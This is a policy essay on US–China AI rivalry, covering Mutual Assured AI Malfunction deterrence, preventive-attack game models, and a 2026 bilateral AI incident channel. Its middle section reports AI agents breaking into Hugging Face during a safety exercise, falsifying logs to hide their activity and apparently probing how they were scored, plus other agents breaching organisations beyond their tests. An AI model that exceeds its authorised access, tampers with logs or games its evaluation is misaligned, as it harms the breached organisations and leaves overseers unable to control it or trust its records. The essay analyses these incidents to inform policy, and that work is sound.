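In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, many players wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system that threatened the American position. A 2025 proposal would use the fear of such sabotage to keep the peace. Neither the United States nor China would try to reach superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone if each expected the other to wreck the attempt. Several RAND analysts think this arrangement could itself start a war.

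### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

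Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whatever happens next. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. The threatened state will therefore try to disable the project, at first perhaps by secretly sabotaging training runs and eventually by destroying equipment. Since each power can foresee this, neither tries to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would already behave this way and should make the arrangement more stable.

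The threat produces restraint only if the threatened state can detect the project in time, damage it, convince its rival that it would do so, and keep the fight from growing into a wider war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, reviews these conditions most carefully. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, but he notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

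Detection looks feasible. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. He also thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to respond. But Beijing could have excellent intelligence and still not see a threat. Predicting how a new system will affect the balance of power is much harder than finding out that it exists, and influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

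Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Assassinations of researchers are more severe, followed by missile strikes. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. He argues that AI chips are currently concentrated enough to make sabotage fairly easy. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND. He says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

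Better security would make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and less than the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also makes a model's weights easier to steal, so a government that left its laboratories open to sabotage for the sake of stability might invite the kind of theft that intensifies the race in AI 2027.

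It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. A country can approach superintelligence one data centre at a time, without any single event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. He adds that China could start with small attacks, which would show Washington where the limit was.

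However, a government is most likely to keep its attacks secret when they are small. If engineers mistake sabotage for a software fault, the attack may delay their project, but their government will not know it is being warned to stop. Engineers could also mistake a real fault for sabotage. MAIM therefore needs attacks that the victim can attribute but will not feel obliged to avenge, and few attacks are likely to meet both conditions.

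Delaney thinks Washington might well back down, because American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also expects that China, if frightened enough to attack, would accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American hawks might see concessions as weakness, and data centres are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack on them could look broader than China intended. Mazarr adds that a state expecting an attack might hurry to build superintelligence first, since that could let it block the attack.

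### Putting numbers on the argument

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

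By the same figures, the probability that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. This need not lead to war, since the Americans might continue AI development in underground data centres, but it is a lot of risk for a strategy whose purpose is stability.

These are one researcher's estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each gives 39%, and subtracting ten gives 15%. Delaney notes that the three steps also influence one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

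Even if a threat worked, its effect might not last. Delaney argues that each government would be tempted to restart its project in secret unless it could verify that the other had stopped. MAIM would then need much the same inspections as an arms control treaty, and the two governments would have to introduce them just after threatening or attacking each other.

### The leader may attack first

In MAIM, the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that the leader is more likely to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers three scenarios for preventive war and concludes that war is improbable in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race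 for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables behind the analysis: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. That belief can include expecting a stronger rival to make unbearable demands later. The risk of attack is highest when leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

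A state with the only AGI might have better weapons for an attack and more to lose if a rival caught up. This could explain why Burdette and Demelash worry more about the leader. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the United States is ahead and responds to the theft of its model by sabotaging DeepCent. In a real case from 1963, Kennedy inquired about joint action with Moscow against the Chinese nuclear programme, but nothing came of it.

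Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them uninformed is hardly safer, because they might then learn about it from an alarming intelligence report, with only a few days to decide what to do. It would be better to tell them early, while also explaining how uncertain the forecasts are.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. Because history has few close parallels, there is good reason to study the question with games such as RAND's Breakwater.

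### Restraint and resilience

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised MAIM. In his later essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

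Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society harder to damage. Mazarr considers the last of these the most important, and it includes dispersing and protecting data centres, defending power and water systems, and preparing people to cope when services fail.

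The proposal depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and help much more in some fields than in others. He expects that discoveries will still need testing and factories will still take time to build. On this view, no single moment lets one country impose its will, and the greater danger is a growing number of accidents and of attacks by criminals or terrorists. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden change might still act rashly, and that a single profound threshold could change his conclusions.

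His promises would be easy to make and to break, as he partly admits. The investment he wants is also in tension with restraint, because if both governments spend heavily to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's spending as an attempt to get ahead. But the United States can begin building resilience without Chinese agreement and without threatening anyone, an advantage that neither MAIM nor a treaty has.

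Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also choose resilience. Under their strategy, the United States would protect American AI from attack, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. The aim is to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever reaches it first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

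This advice conflicts with MAIM. Burdette and Demelash also want dispersed, hardened data centres, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. Under MAIM, such data centres are a problem, because a state that cannot be sabotaged has less reason to hold back. The resilience strategies are more convincing as ways to prevent an attack, but they leave the race largely unchanged.

### A crisis in a simple game

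A simple game shows why a crisis could lead to either restraint or a faster race. Each power chooses whether to race or hold back. If one races alone, it gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing earns one point more whatever the rival does, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose a crisis convinces both governments that racing by either side endangers both and takes 1.5 points from each. In a second version, the crisis also convinces them that AI is more powerful than they thought, which raises the prize for racing alone from 4 to 6 before the 1.5 points are subtracted.

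| What leaders believe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Racing endangers both | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Racing endangers both, and the prize is larger | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Both race |

Once both powers recognise the shared danger, holding back is the best answer to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best answer to one that races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, because neither power can do better by changing its choice alone. Each power's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q − 0.5(1 − q) and racing is worth 2.5q + 0.5(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above two-thirds. After a frightening accident,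 both governments could want restraint and still race because neither was confident enough that the other would hold back. Talks and inspections could give them that confidence, whereas before the crisis they would have achieved little by themselves.

The crisis also has to convince both governments of the danger. If only Washington is convinced, Beijing still does better by racing whatever Washington does, and Washington's best response is to race as well.

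In the last version both powers race again, and each ends up with 0.5, down from 2 before the crisis. With a shared loss of 1.5, restraint remains stable only while the prize for being the only one to race stays below 4.5. The most hopeful warning shot would therefore show that AI is dangerous without making it look much more useful. Such warning shots may be rare, because an AI system that can frighten political leaders will probably also look useful to their militaries.

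MAIM is meant to lower the payoff for racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage cuts that payoff from 4 to 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing alone is worth 4 − 3s on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once s is above one-third. A moderately reliable threat could then make restraint stable even before a crisis had made leaders aware of a common danger.

But the state threatening sabotage has to be willing to carry it out. If it holds back while its rival races, it gets a payoff of 1. If sabotage is certain to work and restores that payoff to 3, but could start a war worth −10, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 15%. A larger prize for racing alone also makes deterrence harder. If that prize is worth 6, sabotage has to succeed more than 60% of the time to deter a race.

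### RAND's game models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach similar results from a more detailed model. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates its work, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. Any acceleration costs both countries c, for dangers such as losing control of the system. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does when

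(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2. A shared cost c below 2 then produces a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, joint caution is stable, but so is joint acceleration. A crisis that raised c to 3 would therefore make joint caution stable, unless it also raised A to 18, because the left side would then be 4 and still exceed c.

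The researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In this version, AI brings some benefit in every round, and caution is easier to sustain if it brings more benefit than racing before AGI arrives. Suppose that, compared with staying cautious, racing alone gains a country one point when AGI arrives, after allowing for the danger, but loses it half a point in each earlier round. If both countries commit to one strategy from the beginning, caution is stable only while the chance that AGI will arrive in the next round is below one-third. Cooperation can therefore collapse when AGI seems close, even if neither government has changed its mind about the prize or the danger.

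Countries can also agree to be cautious, with each threatening to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, and it becomes weaker as AGI gets closer because AGI may arrive before the punishment takes effect. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation needs ways to verify what each side is doing.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his first model, the United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. He then adds new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes growing shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

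The two RAND publications disagree about repetition. Abraham and colleagues conclude that it can help under the right conditions, while Root concludes that it makes competition worse. Both agree that shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Root's result also suggests a risk in MAIM, because sabotage may become another way of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use sabotage only against a bid for dominance, but a government could easily persuade itself that any successful Chinese or American project was such a bid.

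Abraham and colleagues list the simplifications in their model. The most important one for a crisis is the assumption that both countries see the same prize and the same danger. After Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union did not even share an estimate of how many missiles existed.

### When someone claims a breakthrough

Before choosing among these strategies, a president needs to know whether the rival is really close. In Two Moonshots, RAND's exercise about a Chinese programme and an American company's claim to have reached AGI, players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Predd and colleagues report that these estimates depended in turn on what each player meant by AGI. Officials who define AGI differently could read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether they had days or years.

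A government could decide beforehand which abilities would count as a breakthrough, who would test a company's claim, and how quickly. Otherwise, a president might sabotage a project that had produced only an impressive demonstration.

While the experts were checking, the government could take precautions that would do little harm if the claim turned out to be false. It could tighten protection of nuclear command systems and power networks, and ask Beijing what it knew. Moving bombers or attacking a data centre would be much harder to reverse.

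Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should prepare war plans, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival's project have better options. This makes some sense, because an improvised attack could be more destructive than a planned one. But leaders in a crisis tend to choose from proposals that have already been drafted, and a president who is given only plans for sabotage is more likely to choose sabotage. Officials would therefore need to draft an offer to Beijing as well, specifying which American projects would pause, for how long, and what each country would let the other inspect.

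## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, a much more modest step than pausing American AI projects. Within a week, the White House announced that China had agreed. The two governments had already decided in May to hold talks on AI. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into another American company, Hugging Face, but the break-in seems to have influenced only part of what the governments agreed in September.

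### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

The first AI alarm of 2026 came in spring, when officials began to worry about who might use Claude Mythos to find software weaknesses. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. This protocol matches the concern about Mythos. But Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance".

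On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit had announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. The dialogue and the visit were therefore both planned about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

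The idea already had a precedent in May, because the dialogue that Biden and Xi set up had met once, in Geneva in 2024. Mythos may have helped revive the idea, but both governments already knew that such talks were possible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that investigated the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scoring them.

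On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then switched to an open Chinese model. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Delangue shares Xi's view that open models make companies safer. People in Beijing could therefore see the break-in as an argument for Chinese AI, and people in Washington as an argument for better control of American AI.

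Washington and Beijing had no reason to accuse each other over Hugging Face, because American AI agents had attacked an American company. The same attack on a Chinese target would have been far more dangerous. OpenAI's finding came a week after the attack ended, and during that week American officials could not have told Beijing with any confidence whose agents were responsible. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which investigators also need a week to find the culprit, was fairly realistic about the timing.

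### The September agreement

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the conversation as part of trade and economic consultations. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already met in Geneva.

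Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published the results of Xi's visit. The two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the document does not define an incident.

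The announcement came five days after the proposal. The 1963 hotline took six months, but its negotiators were writing a detailed agreement, while the White House only had to write a sentence.

The presidents also supported lower tariffs on $30 billion of less sensitive goods in each direction, set up a working group on farm trade, and activated the trade and investment boards they had planned in May. They were still working on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths, according to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). One of Xi's main requests was looser chip controls.

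Nothing suggests that either side made a trade concession to get the AI channel. Washington did not relax its chip controls afterwards, and in November it tightened them. The two presidents wanted a successful summit, and the channel was more likely one of several items they could agree on without giving up much.

### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

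By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue had met again. VOA had expected the next round around the Shenzhen summit, where the presidents met on 19 November. They discussed AI there, and the governments may count that as the exchange they had promised. But neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a separate session or any progress on the channel. A delay would not be unusual, since the Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May, did not hold its first meeting until 13 November, by video.

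The most specific result was the unwritten understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in two ways in the same interview. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower. If a ship's automatic defences fired on a militia boat, as in the Hoover wargame, that would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

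Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He expects repeated fatal mistakes until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. He also complains that too few concrete scenarios show how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

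On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. This was surprising because he had told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By then a series of technical outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had turned against the unlimited building of data centres. Trump therefore had domestic reasons to sound more careful about AI, whatever he and Xi had agreed.

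### American and Chinese descriptions

The two governments do not describe their talks in the same way.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Guardrails, and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with AI always under human control |
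| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Closer communication on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control |

The two governments also disagree on what to call the technology. The White House said in September that both leaders would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". China's own statement the next day called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported, although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. In November Trump told reporters that Xi liked the term too, but Xinhua's report of their meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

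Using the term "super intelligence" is mostly a trivial courtesy to Trump, but it could matter once officials have to write rules. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, but most researchers do not. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not a "super intelligence" incident.

The disagreement over regulation is larger. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China had already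 founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Beijing benefits from talking about human control even if the dialogue achieves nothing, because other countries may see China as the more responsible power. A narrow channel for accidents suits Washington because it does not commit American companies to any rules. The September text was vague enough for each president to interpret it as the agreement he preferred.

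### Did the incidents cause the agreement?

The July break-in could have led to the incident channel, which first appears in the governments' public plans in September, but it cannot have led to the dialogue or the Washington summit, since both were already planned by 19 May.

The best evidence that it did is the change in the reasons Bessent gave. In May he spoke about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the September summit he again mentioned cyberattacks by non-state actors, but added the danger of agents behaving in uncontrolled ways, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). This had happened at Hugging Face, where the protocol he described in May would have been of little use because no criminal had stolen or misused the model.

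The United States also had good reason to propose the channel. The escaped agents were American, and US officials would want a quick way to tell Beijing that a future attack was an accident. Chinese officials accepted the proposal within days, although they could have objected, as they have to military hotlines, that the channel mainly protected the side taking the risks. Perhaps they accepted because a warning about runaway agents also helps the receiving country defend its networks.

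Bessent's proposal for an incident channel has possible explanations other than the break-in. Kyle Chan had proposed an emergency hotline before the May summit, so the idea was available without the break-in. Officials preparing a dialogue would need a first project for it, and a channel is a natural choice. The two presidents, who met three times in seven months, also needed new things to announce. The speeches at the UN Security Council in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for incident reporting cannot have prompted the proposal, because they took place on 23 September, three days after Bessent made it.

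How much credit the break-in deserves depends on how likely a channel was without it. Suppose that an observer in June would have put the chance at 40%, and that the incidents of the summer raised it to 60%. If they made no one less willing to agree, the probability that there would have been no channel without them is

(0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

If the chance in June was only 20%, the same formula gives 0.67. Nobody recorded such a forecast, but a very low starting figure is hard to defend because talks were already planned and a channel requires little of either side. The break-in probably made the channel more likely and widened its purpose to include accidents, but the channel is much less likely to have depended on it.

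The Hugging Face break-in met three of the five conditions that helped earlier accidents lead to agreements. Investigators established the cause within weeks, a modest solution was ready, and the two governments had a common interest in it. But they had no international body to draft the text, and little of the known harm crossed a border. These two gaps may partly explain why the break-in helped produce just a sentence in a fact sheet, while Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months.

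Mythos may have had more influence than the break-in, because it came before the Beijing summit, when the governments decided to talk. But the evidence for that is mostly timing, and Bessent's explanation in May was that China wanted guardrails because it was behind.

### What the governments would have to report

Both governments have said they want prompt warnings, but neither has said publicly what would trigger one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted this gap the day after the announcement. The gap remained in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

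The specialists VOA interviewed differ on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a government should give notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

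The events of 2026 show how much these definitions differ. Triolo's would include the break-in at Hugging Face, although both the agents and the victim were American, while Chan's might well exclude it. Even Triolo's would exclude the Australian breach because it happened in a third country, but Beijing would surely want to know that an American agent was entering government systems abroad. A channel limited to disasters could therefore miss the events that would warn both governments of a coming disaster.

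Triolo also points out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about. Each would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree with the other on when to share those reports. A US reporting requirement would be awkward for an administration that wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". If reporting stays voluntary, Washington will learn about an accident when a company chooses to disclose it. The Chinese government has more power over companies, but local officials and executives may still hide bad news from Beijing, as officials often do in secretive systems.

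Setting a deadline is hard because somebody has to decide when it starts to run. In July, a 24-hour rule could have started with the attack on 11 July, Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July or OpenAI's finding on 20 July. A rule that starts only when a developer is sure of the cause would have allowed nine days of silence after the attack began. It would be better to send a first warning on suspicion and correct it later, but each government would have to trust the other not to treat an early, mistaken message as a lie.

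Sisson argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or something equally critical, should reach both leaders quickly. That suggests a two-level channel, with technical staff handling most alerts and a separate route for the few that could start a war. Triolo likewise expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, who could belong to existing AI safety institutes or to new regulators.

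An honest alert could also give away secrets. To explain how an agent got out, a developer might have to reveal what the agent can do, how the company guards it and which weaknesses it found in other people's software. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Officials could limit the first message to the affected networks, signs by which defenders can recognise the agents, and a statement that no government sent them. Even this would tell a rival something, and the receiver would find the claim that no government was involved the hardest to check.

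### How far the channel can go

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, thinks the September summit may already have produced nearly everything current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult. He still sees some use in the dialogue because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

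Sisson is slightly more hopeful. She did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thinks even a modest agreement could become the basis for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Bessent said in New York that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advances.

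The record since May fits both views. Each summit added something, first the dialogue, then the channel, then the oral promises in Shenzhen. But the additions became vaguer, and the channel was still not operating in mid-November. McGuire is probably right that neither government will accept limits on how capable its AI may become. Even without such limits, the two governments can cooperate much more than they do now by agreeing on a form for reporting accidents, naming the people who answer the line, and rehearsing.

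Competition between the two countries is meanwhile working against cooperation, often through the same people. Bessent negotiated the channel, but he said in September that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not. In November he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that argument, an AI incident is a reason to speed up development, and some of RAND's players reacted the same way. Bessent also takes a harder line on China than Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who has favoured selling it chips.

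In one press conference, Trump promised joint guardrails with Xi and also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. His description of American policy is fair, and it explains why chips stayed out of the talks. China may not accept this arrangement indefinitely, and it could retaliate by restricting minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

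The next summit, at the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, will probably be mainly about tariffs and the trade truce. Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI, which helped them agree quickly in September. But given China's habit of closing channels, this overlap also means a dispute over chips or tariffs could easily interrupt the work on AI incidents before either side has sent the first alert.

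## How often international crises are followed by less tension

The break-in at Hugging Face probably helped the United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents, but one case cannot show how crises usually turn out. Political scientists have compiled records of hundreds of crises. About four in ten crises since 1945 led to serious clashes or full-scale war, and rivals that clashed repeatedly tended to become more aggressive. How often crises led to cooperation is much harder to learn, because the main dataset instead records whether the same adversaries had another crisis within five years.

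### How researchers count crises

The International Crisis Behavior Project (ICB), founded in 1975, has catalogued 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) defines a state as being in crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. An international crisis also requires a sharp worsening of relations between adversaries and a challenge to the existing order, at least in their region.

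The military condition excludes many events. Neither Washington nor Beijing expected to fight over Claude Mythos or the agents at Hugging Face, so those would not count, and Chernobyl presumably would not either. ICB figures are therefore most useful for military incidents, or for an AI theft or accident that has already turned into a confrontation. The project's website also has a separate collection of "near crises", which may be a better comparison for milder AI incidents.

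A crisis can also exist for only one side. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* describes research that found 109 such cases between 1918 and 1994, in which states behaved significantly differently. A capability surprise could easily be one-sided. If American officials learned that a Chinese laboratory was far ahead of its American rivals, they might feel they had days to act, while officials in Beijing saw nothing unusual and did not realize they needed to reassure anyone.

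Brecher and Wilkenfeld classify a crisis's outcome as "tension escalation" if the main adversaries had another crisis within five years, and as "tension reduction" if they did not. Israel and Egypt's crisis of 1955–56 counts as escalation because the Suez crisis followed in 1956. The 1964 quarrel between the United States and Panama counts as reduction. The codebook entry gives no totals for either category and does not separate great powers or nuclear-armed pairs from other states.

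Applying the rule takes judgement. Less than five years after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides in the 1967 Six-Day War. A coder who treated them as main adversaries in that war would have to record the missile crisis as an escalation, even though it is the best-known example of a crisis followed by a thaw. The codebook also lists the 1983 exercise Able Archer as a crisis that "faded" when it ended, although historians dispute how alarmed Soviet leaders were.

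### How often crises turn violent

The published figures on violence are clearer. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) uses the ICB data to calculate base rates, the historical frequencies a forecaster can start from before considering the details of a new case. Roughly a quarter of crises since 1945 involved no violence, about a third involved minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17% full-scale war.

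Rao's point is that forecasters should start from crises, not from all pairs of countries. Most pairs have no active dispute and almost never fight, so a base rate taken from them makes nearly every warning look hysterical. Once a crisis has begun, the way it began is informative:

| Crises since 1945 | Share reaching serious clashes or war |
|---|---|
| Began with violence | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move | 19% |
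| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% |
| Lower stakes | 37% |

An AI crisis would not fit neatly into any one of these groups. Many of the imagined triggers are non-violent, which suggests a risk of around 20%. But leaders who thought a rival was about to reach superintelligence might well see an existential threat, which suggests a risk of 69%. A forecaster cannot simply average the two figures, because they come from overlapping sets of crises. A capability surprise would belong in Brecher and Wilkenfeld's category for crises that begin with an intelligence report or a change in a weapon system, but Rao gives no figure for that category.

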